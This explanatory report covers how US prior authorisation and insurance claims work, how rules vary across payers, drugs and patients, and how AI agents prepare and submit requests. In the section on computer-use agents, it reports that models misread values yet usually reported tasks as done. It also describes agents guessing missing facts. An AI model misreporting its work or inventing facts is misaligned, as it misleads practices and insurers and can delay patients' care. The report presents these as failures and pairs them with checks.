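# AI agents in US insurance claims and prior authorisation, and whether seeing the whole process gives a firm market power

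## How prior authorisation requests and insurance claims are processed

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval that a US doctor must often get before giving a test, treatment or drug. Without it, the insurer will not pay. A claim is the bill that the doctor or hospital sends the insurer afterwards. Although both concern the same patient and service, different staff usually handle them, using different software and sometimes working at different companies. The rules also vary by insurer, plan and service.

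Employers provide health insurance to almost 157 million people under 65 in the US, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) by KFF, a nonprofit health research organisation. Medicare covers people over 65 and some disabled people, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. Private companies run a large part of both programmes, including Medicare Advantage plans, which people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. The industry calls whoever pays for care the payer, and the doctor, clinic, hospital or supplier that delivers it the provider.

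Payers use prior authorisation to limit spending on unnecessary care. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites some studies in which the practice cut costs without harming quality and others that raise concerns about harm to patients. Both payers and providers now buy AI agents, programs built on language models, to do this work. Because the rules are so scattered, the first firm to see cases all the way from request to payment might gain a lead that rivals cannot close, and with it the power to raise prices. Whether it would depends partly on who handles each step today and what they can see.

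### The request

For example, a doctor might want an MRI for a patient whose hand is still painful and weak five months after a fall. The patient might have a commercial plan from UnitedHealthcare, the largest US commercial insurer, which publishes its rules for scans in *Outpatient radiology prior authorization program* (2026).

The doctor's office first checks whether the patient has cover that day, and under which plan. This is hard because enrolment data reach providers late, and names and addresses often differ between the payer's system and the provider's, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's account of a workshop with health executives and officials. If the patient hands over an old insurance card, the office may never send a request to the right insurer. An insurer such as UnitedHealthcare may then deny the claim, and a provider such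 as an imaging centre has to appeal.

Next the office finds out whether the scan needs approval. UnitedHealthcare requires it for CT, MRI and PET scans and a few related tests in outpatient and office settings, but not for the same scans in an emergency room, in an urgent care centre or during a hospital stay. It requires no approval when it is the patient's secondary insurer. In one family of plans, the patient rather than the doctor must request approval, except in Colorado. Medicare Advantage members don't need UnitedHealthcare's approval for a CT or MRI. The rules vary even more between insurers. To save offices some of the work of interpreting its rules, UnitedHealthcare lets them notify it of a planned scan and tells them whether a clinical review must follow.

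The insurer may then ask for the procedure code, the diagnosis code, the symptoms with their severity and duration, earlier tests, and the treatments the patient has tried, with doses and dates. Staff find these in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the patient's chart, where much of the detail is in free-text notes. Dates can affect the decision. One Medicare Advantage plan refused an MRI to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of provider-directed treatment in the previous three months. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General of refusals by 15 large insurers, describes the case.

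The office submits the request on the insurer's website or by phone and gets a ten-digit case number, which is not an approval. The Peterson institute estimates that 40% of these transactions across the industry are automated; most of the rest go by phone, fax or manual entry. Some requests go to a company that the insurer has hired to review them. eviCore (2023), which reviews scans for insurers, handles these requests for Priority Health and approves a particular procedure at a particular facility. Home health agencies told Thomas, Daus and colleagues (2025) that some agencies use ten or more separate portals (*Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage*).

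The payer's software commonly approves the plain cases and sends the other requests to staff. A nurse compares the records with the plan's clinical criteria and passes any request they cannot approve to a physician, often the plan's medical director. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this sequence in a simulator for testing AI agents, including the rule that each reviewer must be independent of the one before. The payer can approve the request, ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor wanted, or deny it. MACPAC distinguishes two kinds of denial. An administrative denial means that the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the plan's network, or the form is incomplete. A medical-necessity denial means that the payer does not accept that this patient needs the care. The doctor's office often cannot tell which kind of denial a request risks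 when sending it, because a data error can hide a clinical question.

If the reviewer doubts that the care is needed, the ordering doctor can ask for a peer-to-peer review, which is a call with a physician on the payer's side to add clinical facts or discuss alternatives. At UnitedHealthcare, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant may make the call instead, and the call can take place before or after a denial.

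When an insurer approves a request, it issues an authorisation number. UnitedHealthcare's is valid for one procedure on one date within 45 days. The ordering office must give the number to the imaging centre, which must confirm before scanning that a decision has been made. If the radiologist switches to a different scan, the insurer's conversion table may cover the change. If it doesn't, someone must amend the request within two business days, or submit a new one if the new scan is of a separate part of the body.

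The patient with the injured hand is also a real case from the inspector's files. The patient's Medicare Advantage plan, which the report does not name, refused the MRI because its own criteria required an X-ray first. Medicare's rule for MRIs has no such requirement, and the inspector's physicians noted that an X-ray can miss injuries to small bones, muscles and ligaments, and that ligaments might retract during the delay. A patient in this position can go without the MRI, pay out of pocket or appeal. This denial was overturned on appeal. The criterion would be harder to defend now because, since the 2024 plan year, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage plans from covering less than traditional Medicare does.

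### How often payers refuse

The best public count of prior authorisation decisions covers Medicare Advantage. Insurers made 52.8 million decisions in 2024 for about 33 million members, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They approved 48.7 million in full and refused 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for only a few kinds of service, completed about 628,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024.

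Those shares come to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so about 9% of refusals were reversed and some 3.6 million were never appealed. The four-fifths reversal rate is a poor estimate of how many refusals were wrong, because doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, and an appeal can succeed simply because the office has now sent the missing document. The inspector's random sample is a better guide. Its reviewers judged that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, though the sample came from a single week in June 2019, before the rules on criteria changed.

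KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. The refusal rate in the 2024 count was 7.7%, but some of the increase is probably due to a difference in weighting. KFF weighted its averages by membership, whereas the 2024 count gives every request the same weight. UnitedHealth handles few requests per member and refuses a large share of them, so weighting by membership raises the average. Insurers answered the median standard request in about a day, although federal rules allowed 14 days. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the federal insurance marketplace lack this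 safeguard.

### The claim

An authorisation number does not guarantee that the provider will be paid for the scan. To get paid, staff or software first turn the record of the visit into standard diagnosis and procedure codes. One scan can produce two charges, a technical one for taking the images and a professional one for the radiologist's reading. If nobody sought approval, UnitedHealthcare may deny the technical charge but not the professional one. If it refused the scan on clinical grounds and the centre went ahead anyway, it can deny both.

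Billing software then checks the claim for gaps and sends it to a clearinghouse, an intermediary that passes claims electronically between providers and payers. In 2021, 97% of medical claims were sent electronically, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 2022 merger ruling in *United States v. UnitedHealth Group*. No clearinghouse connects directly to every provider and payer, so a claim often passes through more than one before it reaches the payer.

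The payer's software runs the claim through "edits", rules that determine whether to pay or reject it. The first pass covers every claim and takes milliseconds. Some edits are common across the industry, such as those that catch duplicates. Others are based on one payer's policies, and payers keep these custom edits confidential because they contain their methods of controlling costs. A second pass, usually after the payer has decided the claim, can involve a lot of manual review. The payer then sends the money or a denial, along with a notice explaining how it reached the amount.

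Medicare Advantage insurers denied 56.2 million payment requests in 2018, or 9.5% of the total, compared with 1.5 million authorisation requests. The inspector's reviewers judged that 18% of the payment denials in their sample should have been paid, and most of these were caused by human error or faulty programming. One insurer denied a claim for a 74-year-old's radiation therapy because its system misread the dates it had authorised. The insurer paid after the provider sent a screenshot of the approval. Another insurer's software selected the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, and the insurer reported that the same fault might have affected 163 more payment requests. Providers in the plan's network contest such denials through the insurer's own dispute process, while those outside it file a formal appeal.

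### Who pays, and who sees what

KFF's employer survey found that 71% of covered workers, and 85% of those at firms with 200 or more workers, are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays for care from its own money and hires an insurer only to run the plan and provide its network of doctors. These employers can choose different benefits and controls, and UnitedHealthcare's rules for scans exclude some of them. A doctor's office may therefore face different requirements for two patients with cards from the same insurer.

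Each party sees part of the case:

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The chart it keeps, its requests to every payer, the answers and the payments | Payers' custom edits and internal review notes |
| Payer | Its own members' requests, with the records attached, the rule, the decision and the payment | The rest of the chart; rival payers' custom edits and decisions |
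| Outside review company | Requests and evidence for the payers that hire it | Claims and payments, unless the payer shares them |
| Owner of clinical criteria | The rules that it licenses to payers | Individual cases, unless it also runs the reviews |
| EHR vendor | Orders, charts and the provider's workflow, as far as contracts allow | The payer's internal review |
| Clearinghouse | Claims from many providers to many payers, often with the outcome | The full chart; the reviewers' discussions |
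| Pharmacy benefit manager, which runs drug cover for payers | Drug requests and pharmacy claims | The scan and its claim |
| Employer with a self-funded plan | Reports on its plan's costs and use | Most of the detail of single cases |
| Patient | The decision letter and the bill | The edits and the exchanges between offices |

A payer comes nearest to seeing the whole process, but only for its own members. A clearinghouse sees the most across payers. The court found that claims data from after the payer's decision can include contract terms, edits, benefit design and the amount paid, although a clearinghouse may reuse data only where customers and the law permit it. The other parties depend on the criteria owner for the text of many medical policies, and on the EHR vendor for the screens on which doctors would have to see them. Employers bear much of the cost, but 21% of firms with 200 or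 more workers told KFF they did not know whether their main plan required approval for more services than a year earlier.

### What an AI agent is

Claims and prior authorisation processing has long relied on automation. Most of it uses what MACPAC calls rules-based algorithms, which are chains of if-then statements such as "if the patient has this diagnosis and has already had an X-ray, approve the MRI". Someone must write every rule in advance, and each fact must be in the field where the program expects it. The program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so its mistakes are fairly easy to trace, but it repeats them on every similar claim until somebody notices. Generative AI can work from free text, so it can summarise a patient's chart or draft a letter to an insurer, but on its own it only produces a document, and a person has to take the next step.

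An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, choosing an action, using a software tool and reading the result before choosing the next action. In the simulator that Chen and colleagues built, an agent on the provider's side has to confirm cover, find evidence in the chart, file the request, answer the payer's questions, argue the case in a peer-to-peer conversation and appeal if needed. Human annotators needed 21 steps on average to complete these and related tasks. Some agents work through structured connections to each program. Others, known as computer-use agents, use screens and websites as a person would, which suits an office that has to use ten portals that do not connect to its own software.

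An agent can handle a form that no programmer foresaw, but it may also handle the same case differently on two occasions. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, as often in a real office, it cannot take back a request once it has sent it. Payers have moved cautiously. The states and Medicaid plans that MACPAC interviewed still relied mostly on if-then rules. Those that let software decide requests said that the software could approve them or pass them to a clinician, but could not refuse care on medical grounds.

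## How the rules differ between offices, insurers, drugs and patients

An agent that can handle unfamiliar forms and rules is worth more when they vary more from case to case. In US health insurance, they vary with the office sending the request, the payer receiving it, the drug or service, and the patient.

### Offices

CAQH (2025), an industry nonprofit, collected figures from more than 600 provider organisations and health plans and found that 98% of medical claims were fully electronic, compared with only 40% of prior authorisations. The prior authorisation share had risen from 31% two years earlier. Part of the reason for the gap is that a claim consists mostly of codes, while a prior authorisation request needs supporting records, which offices rarely send in a form that the payer's software can process. Only 24% of attachments were fully electronic, down from 32% the year before, after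 a ransomware attack in February 2024 on Change Healthcare, a large clearinghouse, forced many offices to go back to sending documents by hand.

The insurers' trade association, AHIP (2025), found that providers sent 45% of prior authorisation requests for medical services and 47% of those for drugs by phone, fax or post. Others go through insurers' websites, where office staff retype facts from the chart. Even the largest companies, such as the pharmacy benefit manager CVS Caremark, still use paper. For one 2026 Medicare plan, a doctor prescribing the arthritis drug etanercept can circle the answers on Caremark's *Prescriber Criteria Form* (2026), sign it and fax it back.

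Offices also differ in how much staff time they can give to prior authorisation. Physicians told the American Medical Association (AMA) that a practice handles 39 requests per doctor each week, which takes 13 hours, and that 40% of practices have staff who do nothing else, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Physicians vs. prior authorization*. The AMA campaigns against prior authorisation, and doctors were estimating their own workload, so the hours may be too high. But a practice with a full-time specialist probably knows which documents each insurer requires, while a small practice may have to find out each time.

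### Payers

Insurers differ on which services and drugs need approval. In *Variation and Standardization in Prior Authorization Requirements*, Zaari Jabri and colleagues (2025) compared the provider manuals of four commercial insurers (Aetna, Humana, UnitedHealthcare and Anthem's California business). They used language models to sort the billing codes for services and drugs and the rules attached to them, then checked the results by hand. Of the 5,475 codes that needed approval from at least one insurer, 157 (3%) needed it from all four and 3,088 (56%) from only one. Humana required approval for 3,048 codes and Aetna for 1,162.

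The 3% figure is widely quoted, including by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, but it makes the insurers look further apart than they are. Aetna's list is so short that the overlap could not have exceeded 21% even if the other three had required approval for everything on it, and adding another insurer can only lower the share. The team's published version, in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in May 2026, left out Anthem, and the overlap rose to 638 of 4,645 codes, or 14%, according to AJMC's *Commercial Insurer Prior Authorization Rules Remain Highly Fragmented* (2026). The three remaining insurers' lists add up to 6,870 codes in both versions, so the rise seems to come entirely from dropping Anthem, not from the rules converging. On these figures, Humana and UnitedHealthcare both reviewed more than half of the codes Aetna reviewed.

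Counting codes also gives a rare operation the same weight as a common scan. A 2024 study in the *BMJ* avoided this by applying the rules of five large Medicare Advantage insurers to spending under Medicare Part B, which covers outpatient care. According to I.M. Matters' *Prior authorization policies varied widely among insurers* (2024), at least one insurer would have required approval for services that made up 40% of spending, and all five for 12%. The insurers therefore agreed on about 30% of the spending that any of them would have reviewed, which is still a lot of disagreement, but much less than the 3% figure suggests.

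Two insurers that both require approval may do so for different reasons. UnitedHealthcare uses the site of care to decide whether 1,039 medical and surgical services need approval, and Humana does so for nine, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Major insurers share prior authorization requirements for just 14% of services*. Aetna considers the site later, as a condition of approving more than 200 services. Zaari Jabri and colleagues found no code for which all the insurers used the same test to decide whether approval was needed or set the same requirements for getting it.

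The study has gaps that probably hide some of the variety. It covered only the manuals and omitted outside review companies such as eviCore. For the published version, the team used an old model, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, and checked its output by comparing the number of codes it found with the number in each manual. That check would catch a missing code more easily than a misread condition. Humana, one of the insurers studied, also matters less now because it has left the market for employer plans (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

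Payers' rules still differ when they are given the same written policy. Louisiana wrote coverage policies for a set of procedures, and six private companies run Medicaid plans there. *Evaluation of Payer Policies to Reduce Low-Value Medical Device–Based Procedure Use* found that four of the six had put all of the state's policies in their manuals. Three companies required prior authorisation for one of the procedures, while each of the other procedures needed it at only one company. No company required it for all of them.

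### Drugs

For drugs, each plan also has a formulary, a list of the drugs it covers and the conditions attached to each. One common condition is step therapy, which requires the patient to try a cheaper drug first. *Characteristics of Prior Authorization Policies for New Drugs in Medicare Part D* examined how the eight largest insurers in Medicare's drug programme treated 109 drugs in 2020. The number of requirements ranged from 8 at Kaiser Permanente to 187 at Humana. Kaiser's number may be low because it provides care through its own doctors and so has other ways to influence what they prescribe. For 43 of the drugs, at least one large plan set conditions stricter than the drug's approved label.

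The rule also depends on the disease. Etanercept treats several inflammatory conditions, and the Culinary Health Fund, a union health fund in Las Vegas, has separate criteria for each in *Inflammatory Conditions* (2026). An adult with ankylosing spondylitis, an arthritis of the spine, does not have to try another drug first and is approved for six months. A patient with plaque psoriasis must usually have taken an older drug for three months and is approved for three months. The office then has to apply again, with evidence that the drug is working. Insurers may also have separate rules on quantity, as Cigna does for etanercept.

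### Patients

An employer's choice of plan can change the rules for drugs as well as scans. For example, one Cigna policy on preferred drugs applies only to certain employers' drug lists. Secondary cover and late enrolment data make it even harder to tell which rules apply.

Plans differ in how they count a patient's treatment history. Aetna's New Jersey Medicaid plan lets patients with rheumatoid arthritis skip the earlier steps if they have taken a similar advanced drug in the past 120 days, according to Aetna Better Health's *Enbrel* (2026). Aetna's commercial rules set no such time limit. Mass General Brigham Health Plan (2026), a Massachusetts insurer, gives no credit for earlier use of the drug if it came as free samples or through the manufacturer's assistance programme. The Culinary Health Fund treats rheumatoid arthritis patients who have been on etanercept for less than six months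 as new patients. Someone who changes jobs in the fourth month of successful treatment may therefore have to prove again that they needed the drug.

### The same patient under two sets of rules

Suppose a woman has moderately to severely active rheumatoid arthritis, and her rheumatologist prescribes etanercept (Enbrel), a biologic, which is a drug made in living cells. Her blood tests are positive for rheumatoid factor, an antibody common in the disease, and a recent tuberculosis test was negative. She has taken hydroxychloroquine, an older and cheaper pill, for four months without much relief. She has never taken methotrexate, the usual first treatment.

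Under the Culinary Health Fund's rules, her request passes. The fund requires three months on any one conventional drug, and hydroxychloroquine is on its list. Under Aetna's *Enbrel 2003-A SGM P2023a*, the criteria for its commercial plans, the request fails. Aetna requires three months of methotrexate at an adequate dose, unless the patient cannot take it. Small changes to her chart can reverse the result:

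| What the chart shows | Aetna, commercial plans | Culinary Health Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Four months of hydroxychloroquine, never methotrexate | Fails | Passes |
| Three months of methotrexate at 10 mg a week, with no reason for not raising the dose | Fails: the dose must reach 15 mg a week | Passes: no minimum dose |
| Liver disease rules out methotrexate, and no other drug tried | Passes | Fails: she must first try another conventional drug |
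| Three months of methotrexate at 15 mg a week, but no antibody tests | Fails until she has them | Passes: no antibody tests needed |
| At renewal, pain down by 10% and nothing else better | Fails: needs a 20% improvement | Passes: one improved symptom is enough |

Neither payer is stricter on every point. Aetna requires more evidence at the start but approves the drug for 12 months, while the fund approves it for six. For the patient with liver disease, one missing line in the fund's criteria could matter a great deal. The fund's criteria for psoriasis and juvenile arthritis make an exception for patients who cannot take methotrexate, but its criteria for adult rheumatoid arthritis do not. The omission may be deliberate, since she could try sulfasalazine instead, or it may be an oversight that a sensible reviewer would correct.

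Aetna's document is a 2023 edition and the fund's dates from February 2026, so some details of Aetna's rules may have changed. But the main requirements seem to have lasted. Neighborhood Health Plan of Rhode Island (2025) published the same antibody and methotrexate requirements, and Aetna's New Jersey Medicaid plan still had them in July 2026.

The New Jersey plan also requires a patient who has failed on methotrexate to meet one of several other conditions, such as failing on a combination of drugs, being unable to take two other drugs, or having moderate to high disease activity. Nearly anyone with moderately to severely active arthritis would meet the last condition, so a request could succeed or fail on whether the office recorded the level of disease activity. The plan accepts a tuberculosis test from the past 12 months, while Aetna's commercial plans require one from the past six,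 so an office that knows Aetna's rules for one patient can still get them wrong for the next.

Mass General Brigham Health Plan, a third insurer, accepts methotrexate, leflunomide or sulfasalazine as the first step but does not list hydroxychloroquine. The original patient would not meet its requirement, or Aetna's. Three months on sulfasalazine at the highest dose she could tolerate would satisfy Mass General Brigham but not Aetna.

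### Published, proprietary and unwritten rules

Anyone can read Aetna's criteria on its website, and software can turn much of them into a checklist. Federal rules now require Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some marketplace insurers to list every service that needs approval, but not prescription drugs, as KFF explains. Published rules can also be hard to use. The AMA reviewed 15 Medicare Advantage contracts and found hundreds of pages of billing codes without plain explanations, with some disclosures behind passwords, according to *The beginning of the end for prior authorization?* in Becker's ASC Review. Insurers also revise their rules often. Cigna (2026) issues monthly policy updates, some of which doctors must log in to see. The Culinary Health Fund reviewed its etanercept policy once and revised it twice between September 2025 and February 2026.

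Other rules are published, but their owners restrict copying and reuse. The Culinary Health Fund posts its etanercept policy on the open web, but every page carries a notice that the document is confidential and that unauthorised use is forbidden. The policy is a later version of Express Scripts' *Inflammatory Conditions* (2024). Cigna's parent company owns Express Scripts, a pharmacy benefit manager, and Cigna has a policy also titled *Inflammatory Conditions*. Neighborhood Health Plan of Rhode Island likewise uses criteria from CVS Caremark, which has the same parent company as Aetna, and its copy carries a notice forbidding reproduction.

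Many payers take the text of their drug rules from a few large companies, so there are fewer distinct sets of rules than payers. A developer who has worked out the Express Scripts criteria can probably apply most of that work to several payers, but whether the developer may copy the text into a product is a legal question. The Peterson institute found the same arrangement in medical policies, where outside vendors own the criteria that many health plans use.

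The hardest rules to learn are the unwritten ones about how a particular reviewer reads the policy. Aetna requires an "inadequate response" to methotrexate, and one nurse may accept a note that the patient's joints still hurt while another wants a count of swollen joints. The Peterson institute reported that decisions can vary between reviewers within one health plan. Some payers explicitly give reviewers discretion. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *T-Lymphocyte Inhibitor*, a Medicaid policy on a different arthritis drug, lets a reviewer approve a request that fails the criteria if they judge the drug medically necessary. It also lets them treat a request as a renewal if the patient is new to the plan but already taking the drug.

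Payers' confidential claim edits work like unwritten rules, because a provider can only infer them from which claims get paid. An outsider can learn such rules only by watching many decisions, so they matter most to the argument that seeing the whole process gives a firm an advantage. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes federal rules that will require some insurers to open electronic interfaces for requests in 2027, but these interfaces will not reveal a reviewer's habits.

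### Why the rules differ

Some of the variation in rules comes from the choices of whoever pays for the coverage. One employer may accept tighter controls in return for lower costs, while another may pay more to spare its staff the paperwork. If every plan had the same rules, employers would lose that choice.

State law creates further differences. Aetna moved Remicade, a brand of the arthritis drug infliximab, to pharmacy-only cover in most of the commercial plans it insures itself. Doctors treating patients in those plans must now order the drug through an approved specialty pharmacy instead of buying it and billing Aetna. The Rheumatologist listed ten states where the change does not apply because their laws forbid such requirements. The American College of Rheumatology objected that Aetna seemed to be trying to bring more revenue to its parent company, CVS Health. The college's members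 also have money at stake, since practices earn income from drugs they buy and bill for. Aetna kept several cheaper copies of infliximab under its medical cover, so it may also have wanted to steer doctors towards them.

Pharmacy benefit managers negotiate rebates from manufacturers in exchange for a favourable place on a plan's formulary. Each negotiates separately, so they can end up favouring different drugs. Patients who switch plans may then have to change drugs for reasons unrelated to their illness.

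Payers review expensive care to control costs, and the Peterson institute cites estimates that prior authorisation saves as much as 5% of medical and drug spending. But cost control does not explain why Humana's list was more than two and a half times as long as Aetna's. The type of plan does not always explain the differences either. *Regional Disparities in Qualified Health Plans’ Prior Authorization Requirements* examined marketplace plans' rules for pre-exposure prophylaxis, drugs that prevent HIV infection. After adjusting for plan features, it found that plans in the South were about 31 times as likely as plans in the Northeast to require approval.

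Clinical evidence supports some requirements better than others. A tuberculosis test before etanercept protects the patient, because the drug can reactivate a dormant infection. The American College of Rheumatology's guidelines recommend adding a biologic when a patient on the highest tolerable dose of methotrexate has not reached the treatment target, so Aetna's insistence on a proper dose is closer to them than the fund's rule is. It is much harder to find a medical reason for one arm of Aetna to require a tuberculosis test from the past six months while another accepts one from the past 12.

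Insurers' policies have sometimes differed widely from specialists' advice. *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease* reports that in a review of 50 large insurance plans in 2017, 98% had policies inconsistent with the American Gastroenterological Association's guidelines for ulcerative colitis. The same article cites a study in which patients eventually received 93% of specialty drugs. Many of these rules may therefore delay treatment more often than they prevent it.

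## How AI agents prepare and pursue requests for doctors and hospitals

Companies now sell doctors and hospitals AI agents for almost every stage of prior authorisation, from reading the referral to drafting the appeal. Take the woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose request for etanercept would pass under the Culinary Health Fund's rules but fail under Aetna's. Suppose she has an Aetna commercial plan and her family doctor has just faxed a referral to a rheumatology practice that uses an agent.

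### From the fax to a finished request

An AI agent preparing a request often has to read faxed records first. About 70% of healthcare organisations still exchange medical information by fax, according to an estimate in Fierce Healthcare's 2025 article *Tennr clinches $101M to build out AI that automates patient referral process*. A fax arrives as a picture, and one page can mix typed notes, ticked boxes and handwriting. Tennr, a New York company that sells document-reading software to specialist practices and equipment suppliers, built a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to turn these pages into a structured record of the patient, the insurer, the diagnosis and the treatments so far. Tennr says it trained the model, RaeLM, on 100 million anonymised documents, 2.3 billion data fields and 8,000 sets of criteria. It also says it processes 10 million documents a month,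 so it would take about ten months to process as many documents as the model was trained on.

A misreading at this stage can do a lot of damage because every later step relies on the record. For example, Aetna sets a minimum dose of methotrexate, so one wrong digit can reverse the decision. Someone at the practice can check the record against the fax before it enters the chart, but checking every field would use up much of the time saved. Checking only the fields that could change the decision, such as doses and dates, takes less time.

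Next the agent checks eligibility. It sends the patient's name, date of birth and member number to the payer or a clearinghouse, and the reply shows whether the patient has coverage and under which plan. Ordinary software handles this step well because the answer comes back in standard fields. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, lists Availity and Stedi, which connect providers with payers electronically, among more than 20 add-ons that OpenAI launched for its healthcare version of ChatGPT in November 2026. The agent can get a correct answer about the wrong plan if the patient gave an old card. If the payer finds no coverage, staff should ask the patient before anyone cancels the appointment.

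The agent then needs the payer's current policy for this drug and disease. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method of finding it. The system splits policy documents into passages of about 1,200 characters, and a language model adds a short note to each, identifying the payer and the benefit. Without the note, a passage requiring "one conventional drug" would look the same whichever insurer wrote it. The system indexes the passages twice, once for exact words such as billing codes and once for similar meaning. For each question, it merges the two rankings and gives the agent the five best passages, labelled so that the agent can cite them.

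The system passed a check on 214 of its 216 policy citations, but the check compared the agent's report with the passages the agent had received, so a report that faithfully cited the wrong policy would also have passed. The policies were public documents adapted for fictional payers, and real ones are easier to confuse. Aetna's plans, for example, differ in how recent a tuberculosis test must be, so an agent that retrieves the wrong Aetna document will produce a convincing but incorrect checklist. A person can catch this quickly by confirming the plan and the policy's date first.

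Tennr also used payers' criteria in training its model. A model that learned a rule only in training will keep applying it after the insurer changes it, unless the developer retrains the model or supplies the new text with each request. If insurers revised each of the 8,000 sets of criteria once a year, Tennr would face about 150 changes a week. Fierce Healthcare does not report how the company keeps up with changes.

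Once it has the policy, the agent compares it with the chart, one criterion at a time. It should list which criteria the patient meets, which she fails and which the chart leaves open, and cite the page that supports each answer. This patient's positive antibody test counts, as does her tuberculosis test if it is recent enough, but she fails the methotrexate criterion. The list is most useful before anyone sends the request, because the rheumatologist can still prescribe methotrexate first or record why the patient cannot take it.

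An agent may miss a liver condition that a doctor mentioned once, three years ago, and so overlook the exception that would get the drug approved. It may also treat a note that the doctor "discussed methotrexate" as proof that the patient took it, and so give the insurer a false statement. The doctor is usually responsible for that statement. CVS Caremark's form for etanercept, for example, requires the prescriber's signature. The signature can catch errors only if the doctor looks at the evidence behind each answer, and page references make that much quicker.

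Some requests also need a letter. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three language models wrote letters that scored above 97% on a structured scoring sheet, with almost no clinical errors and a thorough account of the drugs each patient had tried. But the models did not consistently include billing codes, the period of approval or the site of care, probably because their training data contains far fewer billing documents and payer manuals than medical texts. These omissions can cause problems, since some insurers use the site of care to decide whether a service needs approval. The paper recommends that ordinary software fill in such details from code lists and payers' catalogues, and that the model write the prose.

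### Three ways to reach the payer

An agent can send the finished request through a structured interface, through the payer's website or by phone. A structured interface directly connects two programs. Software puts each fact in a labelled field, and the payer's system replies in the same form, perhaps with a case number or a list of missing items. Both sides can check the exchange automatically. The main weakness is that most requests and supporting records are still not sent this way.

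An agent may also have a direct connection to the chart. In 2026, Epic, a large EHR company, announced Agent Factory, a tool that lets health systems build their own agents without writing code, according to *Healthcare AI market heats up* in Becker's Hospital Review. An agent that runs inside the EHR does not have to read the chart from a screen, but it still has to get the request to each payer.

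A computer-use agent works with the payer's existing website, so the payer does not have to build anything. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a loop in which a program sends the model a task and the model returns a list of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. The program carries them out in order and sends back a screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI request, for which an agent can copy the facts from the patient's record into the insurer's portal.

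AI agents cost more to run when they work through screens than when they work through code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test in which the best models scored 98% on 52 office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored two to three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. Computer use can also be slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes a task in the company's simulations of a general test of computer work, compared with 75 for an earlier model. That is fast enough for overnight work, but probably too slow when a patient is waiting at the desk.

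Artificial Analysis found that most of the points that models still lost came from misreading values on the screen, and that the models usually reported the work as done anyway. A practice could therefore believe it had sent a correct request until the insurer refused to pay. A simple safeguard is to have the agent return the payer's case number and a copy of the submitted form, and have staff or ordinary software check both against the chart.

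An agent may also fill a gap with a guess. Pearl Health, a US health technology company, gives the example of an agent that has to enter a zip code for San Jose and picks one of the city's many at random. Guessing the date of a tuberculosis test would be more serious, because it would be a false statement to an insurer, so the agent should stop and ask when a required fact is missing. Pearl Health also warns that the privacy contract a provider signs with a model's developer covers only part of such a system. The provider has to find out for itself what happens to patient data in the rest, which could include the program that takes the screenshots.

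Agents fall back on the phone when a payer has no usable website or the website does not explain a delay. A voice agent turns speech into text, passes it to a language model and speaks the reply. It starts with the details of the case and a list of questions, and should finish with a transcript, an answer and a reference number for the call. Infinitus, which automates healthcare phone calls, supplies another of the add-ons on Pennic's list. Most public discussion of voice agents is about calls with patients. Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?*, for example, notes that many people on Medicaid and Medicare Advantage still rely on the phone. There seems to be little public evidence on how well voice agents deal with insurers.

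| Route | What it requires | Likely failures | What staff can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interface | A connection that the payer or a clearinghouse has built | No field for an unusual fact; missing attachments | The exact data sent and the coded reply |
| Computer-use agent | A login to the payer's website | Misread values, guessed entries, a changed page layout | Screenshots, the submitted form and the case number |
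| Voice agent | A phone number and someone, or a menu, to answer | Misheard numbers; a wrong answer from the payer's staff | The recording or transcript and the call reference |

An office that deals with many payers will probably need more than one route. It makes sense to use a structured interface where a payer offers one and slower methods for the rest.

### After the request goes in

The payer may ask for another document while the request is pending, so someone has to keep checking. An agent can take the case number, look up the status and alert staff when something changes. Tennr has launched a network that shows the referring doctor, the specialist and the patient where a referral stands. Its chief executive, Trey Holterman, told Fierce Healthcare that early tests showed a "profound increase" in patients getting through the process, but gave no figures.

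Research prototypes have been weak at this kind of follow-up. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviews 49 studies of healthcare agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. In about 92% of them, the agent could not start work by itself when something happened, such as a message arriving from a payer. About 98% had no working method of detecting drift, which is a loss of accuracy as conditions change. Few of these agents were built for office work, and commercial products may do better. Ordinary software can also make up for most of the agents' inability to respond to events by checking every open case each morning.

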